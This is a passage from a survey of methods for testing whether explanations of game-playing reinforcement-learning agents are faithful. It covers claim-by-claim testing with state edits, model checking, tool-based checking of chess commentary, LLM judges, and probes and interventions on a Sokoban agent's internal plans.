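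Zhang and colleagues also looked for hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. The decision-path explanations contained far fewer. But hallucinations in GPT-4's explanations did not correlate significantly with its prediction errors, and people didn't predict significantly worse after reading an explanation that contained one. They also generally didn't find such explanations less helpful, except in the comparison with template text. The statements that participants marked as false had no significant relationship to those that were false. With only 29 participants, the study could have missed moderate effects. Still, an explanation could be wrong about the contents of a room but lead to a correct prediction because it is right that the agent is exploring, so a simulation test of a whole explanation can't confirm each sentence in it.

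### Predictors that ignore the explanation

Language models are much cheaper than human participants, but they may not use the explanation at all. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of programs that classify texts, for example by topic or emotion. These classifiers were wrong about half of the test texts, so a language model that always gave the correct label would match them about 50% of the time. On several sets of texts, the language models matched them more than 70% of the time when given only the task and the class names. The models were therefore making many of the same mistakes without having seen any of the classifiers' answers. Explanations usually changed the models' predictions only slightly.

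Hiding the class names forced the models to use the explanations, but the best-scoring explanation revealed which hidden label stood for which class and contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

Poché and colleagues used fairly small language models without step-by-step reasoning, and larger ones may behave differently. They recommend including many cases that the classifier gets wrong and using tasks that a language model can't easily solve from general knowledge. For games, this would mean testing a description on the agent's blunders and odd habits, since a predictor that knows how to play well will predict the good moves even without the description.

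### One claim from draft to verdict

Kim and colleagues' method, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), tests an explanation claim by claim. Their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, then tests whether the finished explanation predicts the agent's behavior, using the three Crafter agents they trained with different rewards.

To illustrate the method, they use the claim that an agent "chose to make a stone pickaxe because it prioritized gathering iron." In Crafter, a player needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron, so the claim is plausible for any agent. FAX would handle it as follows:

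1. A language model receives a user's question, a text description of the state, and the agent's action. It can call four tools. One estimates how much each feature of the state contributed to the action, another searches for small changes that would alter the action, a third edits the state, and the last is based on HIGHLIGHTS.
2. The language model writes a draft that includes the claim about iron.
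3. It splits the draft into claims and notes the evidence for each. The claim about iron may rest only on the estimated contributions of features, or on what the language model already knows about Crafter, so it needs a test.
4. The language model works out what should happen if the claim is true. Without iron in the state, the agent should no longer choose to make the pickaxe.
5. The state editor removes the iron, and the agent's network chooses an action in the edited state.
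6. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the claim is refuted, and the final text must drop or rewrite it. If the agent does something else, the claim is corroborated. If the edit was invalid or the result is unclear, the claim is inconclusive, and the final text can include it only as uncertain.

FAX allows up to three tests for each claim. Kim and colleagues don't report a result for the pickaxe claim, and either verdict could be wrong. The agent sees only an area of 9 by 7 cells around itself. An agent pursuing iron could sensibly make the pickaxe before finding any, so making it with no iron in view wouldn't prove that the agent isn't pursuing iron. And if removing the iron opens a path that the iron had blocked, the agent might take that path for a reason unrelated to iron.

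The HIGHLIGHTS tool reports the five critical states in the current game where the choice of action matters most, as measured by Q-values, and what happened to the agent's health and inventory around them. The language model may use this report to come up with claims about the agent's strategy, but Kim and colleagues let it confirm them only with evidence that comes directly from running the agent on a particular state. For example, a highlight of the agent making a pickaxe next to some iron suggests that the agent's goal is to get the iron, but testing this requires running the agent without the iron there.

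### How well the explanations predicted the agents

The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a state and a question such as "Why does the model collect wood?" or "When will the model sleep?" A second language model reads the finished explanation and writes five predictions from it. Each prediction gives a change to the state and the action the agent should take afterwards. The program makes the change, runs the agent and checks whether it takes that action. The faithfulness score is the share of predictions that are correct, averaged over three runs.

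| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Tool outputs shown without a language model | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model free to choose its tools | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of tests | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX without the testing stage | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

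A language model judged the explanations' informativeness and fluency. Every method that used a language model to write explanations scored close to the maximum on fluency, so fluency scores don't help distinguish faithful explanations from the others.

The version with general reflection shows why FAX did better. It began with the same drafts as FAX, but the language model only considered which parts to keep, revise or remove, without running the agent. When Kim and colleagues scored both versions again together, FAX was ahead by 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28) and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. Reflection did not improve on the original drafts. The language model evidently couldn't find the false claims in its own explanations just by rereading them.

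The improvement was largest for "why" questions, where FAX scored 0.54 and the other methods that used a language model scored between 0.08 and 0.13. Such questions can lead a language model to answer from general knowledge of the game, and an unchecked model is most likely to go wrong when it does this.

Kim and colleagues also ran tests with classifiers for diabetes, credit and criminal reoffending, where a random explanation would score about 0.5. A language model without tools scored 0.74, and FAX scored 0.70. When the researchers retrained each classifier without its most important feature, the language model's score fell but FAX's stayed about the same. The language model had apparently been predicting from what it already knew about diabetes or credit, as the models in Poché and colleagues' study did with texts.

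### What the score leaves out

Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions were wrong. FAX's score is also hard to interpret by itself because there was no test without an explanation, which is needed to calculate the normalised gain. The best substitute for that baseline is the 0.14 scored by the language model without tools, whose explanations contain only general knowledge of Crafter and what it could infer from the one state.

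The predictions come from each explanation's own claims, so different explanations face different tests. An explanation that makes one simple claim may get five easy tests, while a more ambitious one gets harder tests and a lower score. Kim and colleagues therefore report informativeness alongside faithfulness. They suggest also testing every explanation on the same fixed set of states, which would penalise explanations for what they omit. Currently, if an explanation never mentions monsters, its score doesn't drop even when monsters are central to the agent's strategy.

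The method and the benchmark also use the same tool on the same state. If FAX tests a claim by removing a tree and the final text reports what the agent did, the second language model can propose the same edit and repeat the answer. In the tests with classifiers, Kim and colleagues gave much less weight to predictions that copied an edit from the explanation, but they describe no such adjustment for Crafter. Some of FAX's advantage may come from reporting these results rather than from a better account of the agent. One hint is that the language model that could choose its tools freely did best on "what if" questions (0.34), which practically ask for an edit. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare FAX with a system that makes as many extra queries to the agent without aiming them at particular claims.

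No people took part, so it isn't known whether the explanations would help a person predict the agents. The writer and the evaluator were the same language model, Qwen3-32B. When a smaller model from the same family was the evaluator, FAX scored 0.28 and the best alternative 0.17, so the ranking stayed the same but the lead was much smaller. The version with testing also required about 2.6 times as much text processing as the version without it.

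All the agents played the same game, and each test involved predicting a single action in an altered version of the state the user had asked about. The benchmark therefore tests local explanations rather than summaries of a strategy across many games. Ten of the 41 scenarios concern the agent's plan, but they too test only a prediction of its next action.

### Edits that make impossible states

A state editor can produce situations that could never occur. In Crafter, a player needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron. Trying to improve the test of the pickaxe claim by giving an agent without a pickaxe plenty of iron, to see if it still makes a stone one, would therefore put it in an impossible state. One of the benchmark's questions, whether an agent would make a wooden pickaxe again if it disappeared from the inventory, could have a similar problem. The agent's observation includes a record of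 its achievements, so the edited state could show that the agent has made a pickaxe but doesn't have one.

The network will still choose an action in an impossible state, and the tool will correctly report it. But the network never learned what to do there, so the action may have little to do with how the agent normally plays. Kim and colleagues count results from impossible states as inconclusive, along with results from edits that change several relevant things at once. This depends on the language model detecting the problem.

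A good edit should obey the rules of the game, but it can produce a state the agent has never seen. Putting the coin in the middle of a CoinRun level exposed the agent's strategy. The game's rules allow this placement, but it never occurred in training, so restricting edits to familiar states would have ruled it out.

### Finding every state with the same action

In a small game, a program can check all the nearby states instead of a few chosen by a language model. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, describe a method that starts from one state and finds the whole connected region in which the agent's action stays the same. It also finds the smallest changes that alter the action. The distance between two states is

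d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − xⱼ′| + Σ 1[xₖ ≠ xₖ′]

The first sum is over numerical features, such as coordinates, and the second counts the other features that differ, such as the passenger's destination. States at a distance of 1 are neighbours. The program runs the agent in each neighbour of the starting state. It goes on to a state's neighbours only if the agent chooses the same action in that state as in the starting state. The result is exact for an agent that always chooses the same action in the same state, because the program runs the agent itself rather than a simpler model of it.

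Elashkin and Grumberg tried this on Taxi, a game with 500 states in which a taxi collects a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid and takes them to one of four places. In one state, the taxi and the passenger were in the same cell, and the trained agent picked the passenger up. The region contained three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi by one cell or putting the passenger somewhere else made the agent drive instead. These results strongly support the explanation "It picks up the passenger because they are in the same place." In another state the agent drove south, and the region contained 125 states with many combinations of passenger and destination. Halfway through training, the agent had wrongly driven north from that state, but not from any neighbouring state.

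The size of a region doesn't show whether the agent's choice is sound, because judging that requires knowing which actions are good in the game. In Taxi, Elashkin and Grumberg interpret the three-state region as a sign of precision. In an empty MiniGrid room, where an agent walks to a goal, they interpret a two-state region as a sign that the agent's decision to move forward is brittle. But several routes across an empty room may be equally short, so an agent that turns one cell earlier may reach the goal in just as few steps.

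The regions can also contain impossible states. The taxi can reach only 404 of the 500 states, but the method treats the other 96 the same way. The search becomes impractical in large games because it has to run the agent in every state of the region and along its border. A faster version stops at the closest states where the action changes. This finds the smallest change to the state that alters the action, but not the whole region. Both versions depend on how the user divides the state into features. If the features are raw pixels, the smallest change might be a few dots that mean nothing to a person.

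### Repairing a broken agent

Developers often want an explanation because their agent is playing badly, and state editing can help people find the fault. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2021 experiment by Olson and colleagues with a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see the position of its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they watched altered states in which the agent would have acted differently.

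Rachum and colleagues propose going a step further and scoring explanation methods by how well they help someone repair an agent. Their benchmark, EvalXRL, is a design with no results yet. A language model that writes code would receive a deliberately broken agent, its source code and one explanation method, which it could use as often as it liked within a budget. It would then try to fix the agent. The score is

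(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

where P is the agent's performance and "clean" refers to the agent without the fault. The benchmark limits the score to between 0 and 1. If the broken agent earns 20 points, the clean one 100 and the repaired one 84, the score is 0.8. The language model might have managed 0.6 from the source code alone, so only the remaining 0.2 would count in favour of the explanation method. In another comparison, the language model would receive a plain description of the fault, which shows how much of the difficulty lies in finding the fault and how much in fixing it.

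One planned fault uses a grid with large treasures worth 10 points and small ones worth 1. Reward clipping, a common technique, makes both worth the same during training, so the agent has no reason to walk further for a large one. The methods Rachum and colleagues plan to test include HIGHLIGHTS, whose clips might show the agent walking past large treasures. They expect at least one method to make the repairs worse for some fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

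A successful repair wouldn't prove that the explanation was true. The language model may recognise a common programming error from its training data, or a wrong explanation may happen to point it to the right part of the code. Rachum and colleagues also accept that a method could help with repairs without helping anyone understand the agent, and that results for a language model may not hold for human developers. They plan to compare the language model's verdicts with those of about 12 people with software engineering experience.

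## Tests of descriptions against exact facts about the game

In a game with known rules, a program can check many statements in a description, so readers don't have to judge whether they sound right. It can check some by looking at the board, such as whether a knight is pinned in chess, and others by working through everything that could happen next. A language model that gets these facts wrong is unlikely to explain an agent's moves correctly, though it could get them all right and still misdescribe the agent.

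### Right answers from a model checker

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, used tasks small enough for a program to compute the true chance of success from every state. The program, a model checker, needs a complete model of the task, including the probability of each result of each action, and a goal such as "eventually reach the exit". The values it computes satisfy

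Q(s, a) = Σ_{s′} P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a)

P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*. V(s) is the best chance of success any player could have from *s*, and it is 1 at the goal. Summing P(s, a, s′)V(s′) over every *s′* gives the exact Q-value of action *a* in state *s*, for a game whose only reward is one point for reaching the goal. An agent has only estimates of these Q-values.

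Suppose an agent on slippery ice is next to the goal. If it moves right, it reaches the goal with probability 0.8, slips into a hole with probability 0.1, and slips onto a safe cell with probability 0.1. From the safe cell, its best chance of success is 0.5. Moving right therefore gives it a chance of success of 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85. If every other action gives a lower chance, moving right is the best action and V(s) is 0.85.

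These values also help identify dead ends and bottlenecks. A state is a dead end if V(s) = 0, because no play can succeed from there. A state is a bottleneck if every successful route passes through it. To test this, the model checker makes the game stop at that state and recalculates the chance of success from the start. If it falls to zero, the state is a bottleneck.

Using exact values would also avoid relying on the agent's own estimates, which is a weakness of most measures of critical states. But exact values assume perfect play after the current action, so an agent that plays badly later may have different critical states from the ones they identify.

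### Asking language models about best play

Gross and Spieker asked language models ten kinds of question about these tasks. Some were about one state, such as which action is best, which is worst, or how likely success is. Others were about several states, such as which of two is safer or whether a group contains a dead end. The models answered in a fixed format so that a program could mark the answers. For each kind of question, the researchers used up to 20 states and favoured hard ones, such as those in which few of the available actions are optimal.

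The table shows the average scores. Qwen3.5 reasons step by step before answering. The other two models differ mainly in size, with 31 billion and 1 billion parameters.

| Task | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 1B | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a slippery frozen lake | 82% | 76% | 42% | 42% |
| Ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage | 99% | 69% | 48% | 64% |
| Measuring water with jugs | 98% | 68% | 34% | 52% |
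| Collecting and delivering an item | 90% | 75% | 48% | 57% |
| Trading stocks | 90% | 78% | 34% | 45% |
| Scheduling jobs | 59% | 64% | 54% | 53% |
| Controlling the water level at a dam | 74% | 63% | 43% | 42% |
| Average | 85% | 70% | 43% | 51% |

Qwen3.5 did best on two classic puzzles whose solutions its training text surely contained. On job scheduling, it did only slightly better than random guessing. Its average of 85% may therefore overstate how well it would understand an unfamiliar game.

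The 1-billion-parameter model's below-chance average is less informative than it looks, because its whole gap from random answers comes from what seem to be only eight questions. In four of the tasks, every answerer scored exactly 0% or 100% on questions about which of two states is safer, and likewise on questions about which is more promising. This suggests that each of these tasks had only one question of each kind. The random answers were right on six of these eight questions and the small model on one. These questions affect the average so much because it gives each kind of question equal weight, however few there are. When the researchers chose states at random instead of favouring hard ones, the small model scored 55%, about the same as random answers (54%).

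Across all answerers, including the random one, the lowest scores were for noticing a dead end in a group of states (59%) and naming the worst action (60%). Dead ends were probably harder, because those questions were yes-or-no and guessing gets half of them right, compared with fewer of the worst-action questions. Missing dead ends is a serious fault in a model that describes critical states, since the choice just before a dead end may lose the game.

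All these questions are about the best possible play, not a particular agent. Gross and Spieker consider answering them correctly necessary for explaining an agent faithfully, because an explanation of a move relies on such facts.

Model checking can also be applied to a particular agent. Once a policy fixes the action in each state, the only uncertainty left is the randomness in the game, and a model checker can compute how likely the agent is to reach the goal or enter any given state. *COOL-MC* (2026) does this for a policy that manages stocks of blood platelets. Clips of an agent playing Frogger can only suggest that it never enters the river. In a small enough version of the game, model checking could prove this, although it would not show why the agent stays out.

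### Taking a chess comment apart

Chess has far too many positions to work through them all, but a program can still determine exactly where the pieces stand, which squares they attack and which moves are legal. Researchers judge the quality of a move with an engine such as Stockfish, which is much stronger than any person but can still be wrong.

Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, combined both kinds of check in ACT-Eval, a system that marks written comments on single chess moves:

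1. GPT-5.4 splits a comment into atomic claims, each with the moves needed to make sense of it, and splits these further into sub-claims.
2. GPT-5.4 then checks the sub-claims with more than 15 tools. One lists the squares that a piece attacks, another plays out a line of moves, and others ask Stockfish for an evaluation.
3. An atomic claim counts as correct only if all its sub-claims are correct. The system leaves out claims that no tool can check.
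4. Where an expert has commented on the same move, GPT-5.4 compares the correct claims with a list of the expert's points and counts how many the comment covers.

In one example, White moves the queen from b1 to e4. According to the comment, this centralises the queen, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares an invasion along the e-file, the column the queen now stands on. The first sub-claim is correct because e4 is a central square. The second is false because the queen does not attack b4. The two pieces are on the same row, so another piece must be between them. The third is false because a pawn on e5 blocks the file. One of the three sub-claims is correct, and the atomic claim fails.

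A reader who didn't set up the board could easily believe all three. Strong players put queens in the centre to attack bishops and use open files, so the comment describes a good queen move in general.

### How often the comments were wrong

Hebbar and colleagues tested six language models on 325 pairs of a position and a move. A chess textbook supplied 75 pairs and an annotated collection of 2026 tournament games supplied 50. These 125 came with points made by experts for comparison. The other 200 used 100 positions in which people are likely to go wrong, each paired once with Stockfish's best move and once with a likely human mistake.

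Four of the models wrote comments both with and without the chess tools. In each pair of figures, the result with tools comes first.

| Model | Sub-claims that were wrong | Expert points covered | Bad moves recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2% / 22.0% | 44.0% / 44.6% | 100% / 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.4% / 20.8% | 58.3% / 45.3% | 97.6% / 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.7% / 10.0% | 48.2% / 58.2% | 53.7% / 22.0% |
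| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.6% / 36.7% | 53.2% / 30.1% | 95.1% / 73.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | – / 44.1% | – / 16.0% | – / 65.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | – / 55.5% | – / 13.9% | – / 41.5% |

Tools reduced errors for all four models, but they didn't reliably help a model find the important points. With tools, GPT-5.4 made fewer than half as many errors but covered no more of the experts' points. No model covered more than 58.3% of those points. Gemini's results with tools might have been higher if it hadn't run out of tool calls and written nothing for 29.8% of the positions.

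The models missed different points, so taking the best comment on each position would have covered 83.1% of the experts' points. The measure is somewhat unfair to a comment that analyses a different but equally sound line, because it gives no credit for points the expert didn't make.

A comment can be free of errors and still leave out the important points. In one position, Black's queen gives check on h4. White's king has to move to g1, and Black's rook then captures a bishop with another check. Moving the rook opens a diagonal, so Black's queen can take White's. One comment explained this and covered both of the expert's points. Another called the move precise and said it builds a "mating net" around an exposed king. Its claims were defensible and it judged the move correctly, but it covered neither point.

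### Judges that miss the errors

Researchers often have a language model score an explanation as a whole, without checking each claim. For example, GCC-Eval, an earlier method for chess comments, gives the model a human comment and Stockfish's analysis and has it score the new comment from 1 to 5. The model has no tools for checking the board. It gave an average score of 4.9 to a comment in which two of the three main claims contained errors.

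To find out how common this was, Hebbar and colleagues scored 1,948 comments with both methods. ACT-Eval marked at least half of the sub-claims as wrong in 451 of them. GCC-Eval still gave 33.5% of these 451 comments a score of 4 or more for relevance, and 14.0% a score that high for completeness.

The 33.5% figure combines very different results for different writers. When GPT-5.4 wrote without tools, 96.9% of its mostly wrong comments got a high relevance score, the same share as among all its comments. For Qwen3-8B, the shares were 8.0% of mostly wrong comments and 7.4% of all comments. The judge's scores therefore separated a fluent model from a less fluent one, but not a model's correct comments from its incorrect ones. Someone trying to improve an explainer could fix its errors and see little change in its score.

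In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) also relied on a judge. Three language models explained 91 failures by agents in Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander. GPT-5 then scored the explanations on six qualities, and one of the researchers reviewed its scores. For Lunar Lander, the researchers also tried a version that left out the game's name and reversed the order of the numbers that describe the state. In this version, explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 scored as well or better on every quality except correctness, which fell. The two models may have been relying partly on what they remembered about the game. DeepSeek-R1's explanations improved on all six qualities.

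The judge in this study, GPT-5, compared each explanation with one written by a person, so its correctness score had a firmer basis than a general impression. But GPT-5 was also one of the three models being judged, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have rated its own explanations more favourably. For Frozen Lake, a model checker could have given exact answers to at least some of the questions, such as whether the agent's last move was a mistake or an unlucky slip on the ice.

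### What the checker itself gets wrong

ACT-Eval still uses a language model to choose the tools and interpret the results, so Hebbar and colleagues had four experienced amateur players judge 50 of the atomic claims without seeing ACT-Eval's verdicts. The players agreed with ACT-Eval 69% to 83% of the time and with each other 73% to 91% of the time.

ACT-Eval is better at confirming that a comment has errors than at certifying that it has none. Each player agreed with 83% to 94% of its rejections, but with only 14% to 57% of its acceptances. The sample contained just 15 accepted claims, and some of the disagreement arose because the researchers counted a player's verdict of "mostly correct" as a rejection. Even so, the true error rates may well be higher than those in the table.

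The tools helped catch errors. Of 29 claims that all four players had confidently called wrong, ACT-Eval missed 21% with tools, while GPT-5.4 missed 48% without them.

Some mistakes come from misreading a correct result. One comment stated that after a knight move, White could not prevent the knight from going to b4. GPT-5.4 tried several White replies and found that the move to b4 was still legal after each, but marked the claim as false even though this evidence supports it. Gemini 3.1 Pro examined the pawn move that would guard b4, found that it seriously weakened White's position, and accepted the claim.

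The error rate also depends on which model checks the comments. GPT-5.4's comments had an error rate of 9.5% when GPT-5.4 checked them and 12.8% when Gemini did. For Gemini's comments, the rate was 7.5% with GPT-5.4 as the checker and 3.2% with Gemini. Each model found a lower error rate in its own comments than the other model did, but both ranked Gemini's comments as the most accurate, followed by GPT-5.4's and then DeepSeek's.

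Two of the players marked comments on 25 moves for their coverage of expert points. Their scores for each comment correlated fairly well with ACT-Eval's (0.73 and 0.75, compared with 0.84 between the two players), but ACT-Eval counted only 33% of the points as covered, while the players counted 41% and 47%. The coverage figures are therefore better for comparing models than as absolute values.

### Good reasons for bad moves

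An agent's mistakes are often what a person most needs to know about. Without tools, the language models were poor at recognising them in chess. Of 265 clearly good or clearly bad moves, 41 were bad. GPT-5.4 called 39 moves bad, and five of them were, while picking 39 moves at random would have found about six. DeepSeek and the larger Qwen model recognised more of the bad moves but also called many good moves bad.

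With tools, GPT-5.4 recognised all 41. But one of the tools was Stockfish's evaluation, and the right answers also came from Stockfish, so this result mostly shows that GPT-5.4 can report an engine's output.

A language model that can't recognise a bad move may invent a justification for it. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) found this in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, a small study of an agent that adjusts electricity generation to follow demand rather than playing a game. For each of three language models, they chose 20 cases in which the agent had adjusted generation in the wrong direction, although its own planner rated the opposite direction as better. GPT-4o and Claude-3-Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 cases, and Gemini did so in 19.

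The researchers asked the models why the agent had chosen the action, which implies that there was a good reason. A neutral question might have produced fewer justifications. The researchers also didn't record how they had picked the 20 cases, and the models are now old. But the numbers in the explanations were correct, so checking them would not have revealed that the models had failed to judge the action.

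If a language model gives a strategic reason for every weak move in a recording, its summary will make a poor agent seem purposeful. Researchers can guard against this by including known blunders and checking whether the summary identifies them as mistakes.

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested whether language models' explanations of their own moves fit those moves. GPT-4.1-mini attempted 200 endgame puzzles, usually choosing a wrong move, and explained its choices. Parfenova removed all mentions of moves from the explanations and had a language model guess the move from the position and the remaining text. Its guess matched GPT-4.1-mini's move 38% to 40% of the time, depending on the style of explanation, and the correct move only 6% to 9% of the time. The explanations mostly supported the model's own choice rather than the correct move.

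GPT-4.1-mini was again the guesser, so it might have chosen the same move a second time from the position alone. Two other models guessed GPT-4.1-mini's move correctly only 6% to 10% of the time. In a test on 50 of the puzzles, these two models did hardly any better with the explanation than with the position alone. Without the moves, the explanation contained little that pointed to a particular choice.

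Correct chess vocabulary wasn't a sign of a correct move either. In rook endings, the model's move was easier to guess when the explanation mentioned a typical idea for such endings than when it didn't (52% compared with 40%), but the move was right less often (9% compared with 14%).

### True statements that explain nothing

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tested whether the ideas in an explanation separate good positions from bad ones. They took 100 positions from master games in which one move keeps a modest advantage and another loses it, and had Stockfish continue the game after each move. They showed a language model four positions that followed the good move and four that followed the weaker one. The model then wrote possible explanations as short programs that return yes or no for any position.

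The researchers ran these programs on 24 new positions. Eight came after the good move and eight came after the weaker move. The last eight also came after the good move, but the player had since lost the advantage through a mistake. A good explanation should give "yes" for the first group and "no" for the other two. Its score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

In one case, the explanation was that Black had a pawn on d6. This fitted the examples because it was true after the good move and false after the weaker one. But the pawn was still on d6 after a later mistake lost the advantage, so it can't have been what made the position good.

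When asked directly, Fable 5 averaged 3.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 6.2%. Tossing a coin for each position would average about 35%. The explanations did much worse because a feature like the pawn on d6 is often present in all eight positions of the third group, which gives a score of zero.

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, first collects ideas that are more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, then picks those that best fit the move in question. This raised the scores to 29.6% for Fable 5 and 20.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a large improvement but still lower than a coin flip would score. Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred BinProp's 59.9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval was 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance.

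### Right about the position, wrong about the agent

Press and Golubev point out that their score does not measure whether the ideas match the engine's internal reasoning. No check of a comment against the position measures this either.

Suppose a chess agent playing White moves its knight from d5 to c7, a square that Black doesn't defend. The knight now checks the king on e8 and attacks the rook on a8. A comment on the move reads, "The knight attacks the king and the rook at once. The king has to move, so White wins the rook." A program can confirm that the knight attacks both pieces, and Stockfish can confirm that White comes out ahead. An expert would also make the same point about the move.

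But if this agent has simply learned to give check whenever it can, the comment describes the position correctly and gives the wrong reason for the move. The agent would have played the same move with the rook on b8, where the knight doesn't attack it and the check gains nothing.

A second agent might have learned to attack rooks and play the same move for that reason. The comment would get the same marks for both agents, because the check uses only the position, the move and the text. It would get those marks even if a program had picked the move at random from the legal ones. To tell the first two agents apart, researchers would have to edit the state, for example by putting Black's king on g8. The knight's move to c7 would then attack the rook without giving check, so only the second agent would have a reason to play it.

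Hebbar and colleagues had GPT-5.4 drop any claim about what a player feared or intended, since such claims can't be checked against the board. A comment that describes a plan passes as long as the follow-up moves are possible. This is sensible for teaching chess, where the reader wants to know what a move achieves, but the dropped claims may be the most important ones in a description of an agent's strategy.

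The check can also wrongly reject a statement that is false of the game but true of the agent. A checker that knew only the rules of CoinRun would reject "Reaching the end wall is valuable" as false, but the statement correctly describes the value estimates of an agent that ran past the coin.

An explanation can depend on the agent only if the explainer has information from the agent as well as from the board. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) connects a language model directly to a chess network to give it some of the agent's information.

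## Evidence from inside the agent about its plans

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one push into the wrong corner can make a level unsolvable. An agent may avoid such mistakes by planning ahead or by habit, for example by keeping boxes away from corners without a target. Researchers can't tell which from its moves alone, so they have to look inside the network.

### When an agent counts as planning

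In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. A network that merely contained a forecast of its own moves would not meet the last condition.

They applied these conditions to an agent that learned Sokoban without being given a model of how the game responds to its actions. According to Dazeley and colleagues, such an agent learns habits rather than goals. But there were signs that this type of agent does more than learn habits. It solves more levels if it first receives the same picture several times without having to move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that six of these "thinking steps" raised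 the success rate of a very similar agent by 4.7%.

The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and carries them over to the next move. Because the numbers belong to particular squares, researchers can look for a plan square by square.

### What a probe can read

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might keep track of whether it will later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. There are five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. They trained a linear probe, which gives each answer *k* a score:

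score(k) = w_k · g

Here g is the list of 32 numbers for the square, and w_k is a list of 32 weights that the probe learns from recorded games. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. It has only 160 weights in total, so it is very unlikely to have learned to solve Sokoban by itself. Probes given the contents of the board instead of the network's activity did far worse.

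When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though some routes had a gap. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, a direct route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the direct one turned out not to work. These replacements are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are examples the researchers picked out. The probes' predictions of the agent's later moves also steadily improved while it stood still for five steps.

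A probe's success doesn't show that the agent uses the information. For example, a probe might be able to read the coin's position from the activity of the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, because the network takes in the whole picture and may pass on details that it never uses. Someone who saw the probe's accuracy could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent was heading for the coin. To test whether the agent uses the information, researchers have to change the activity so that the probe reads a different position, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

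### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues did this by adding the probe's weights for the answer they wanted to the activity at a square:

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers used levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the trained probes' weights for "never" along the short route and those for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with weights from untrained probes.

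| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way: trained / untrained weights | Agent pushes a box the long way: trained / untrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The results for untrained weights varied widely between sets. Some sets worked quite often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can make the agent leave it. The levels were also simple. Each type had 25 hand-made designs, each in eight rotated or mirrored versions.

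Taufeeque and colleagues made similar edits in difficult standard levels, adjusting the strength of each edit to the existing activity. Their results table most clearly illustrates why a probe needs to be tested with an intervention. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and the last column counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives worked without obviously getting a box stuck.

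| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits with the intended effect | In the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The network contains fairly good information about which box comes next, but changing it hardly changes what the agent does. The agent's plan seems to consist mainly of routes for the boxes, and a probe could read at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Still, a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. The researchers changed the activity at only one square at a time, so the rest of the network still held the old plan.

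The box probe also helped explain why the agent often walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. The circles mostly give the agent time to finish its plan, though someone watching a video might take them for confusion. The probe's F1 score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles and by 0.60 at other times. That difference could simply be because the plans were worse when a circle began and had more room to improve. But when the researchers gave the agent six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

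### How much of the Sokoban network researchers understand

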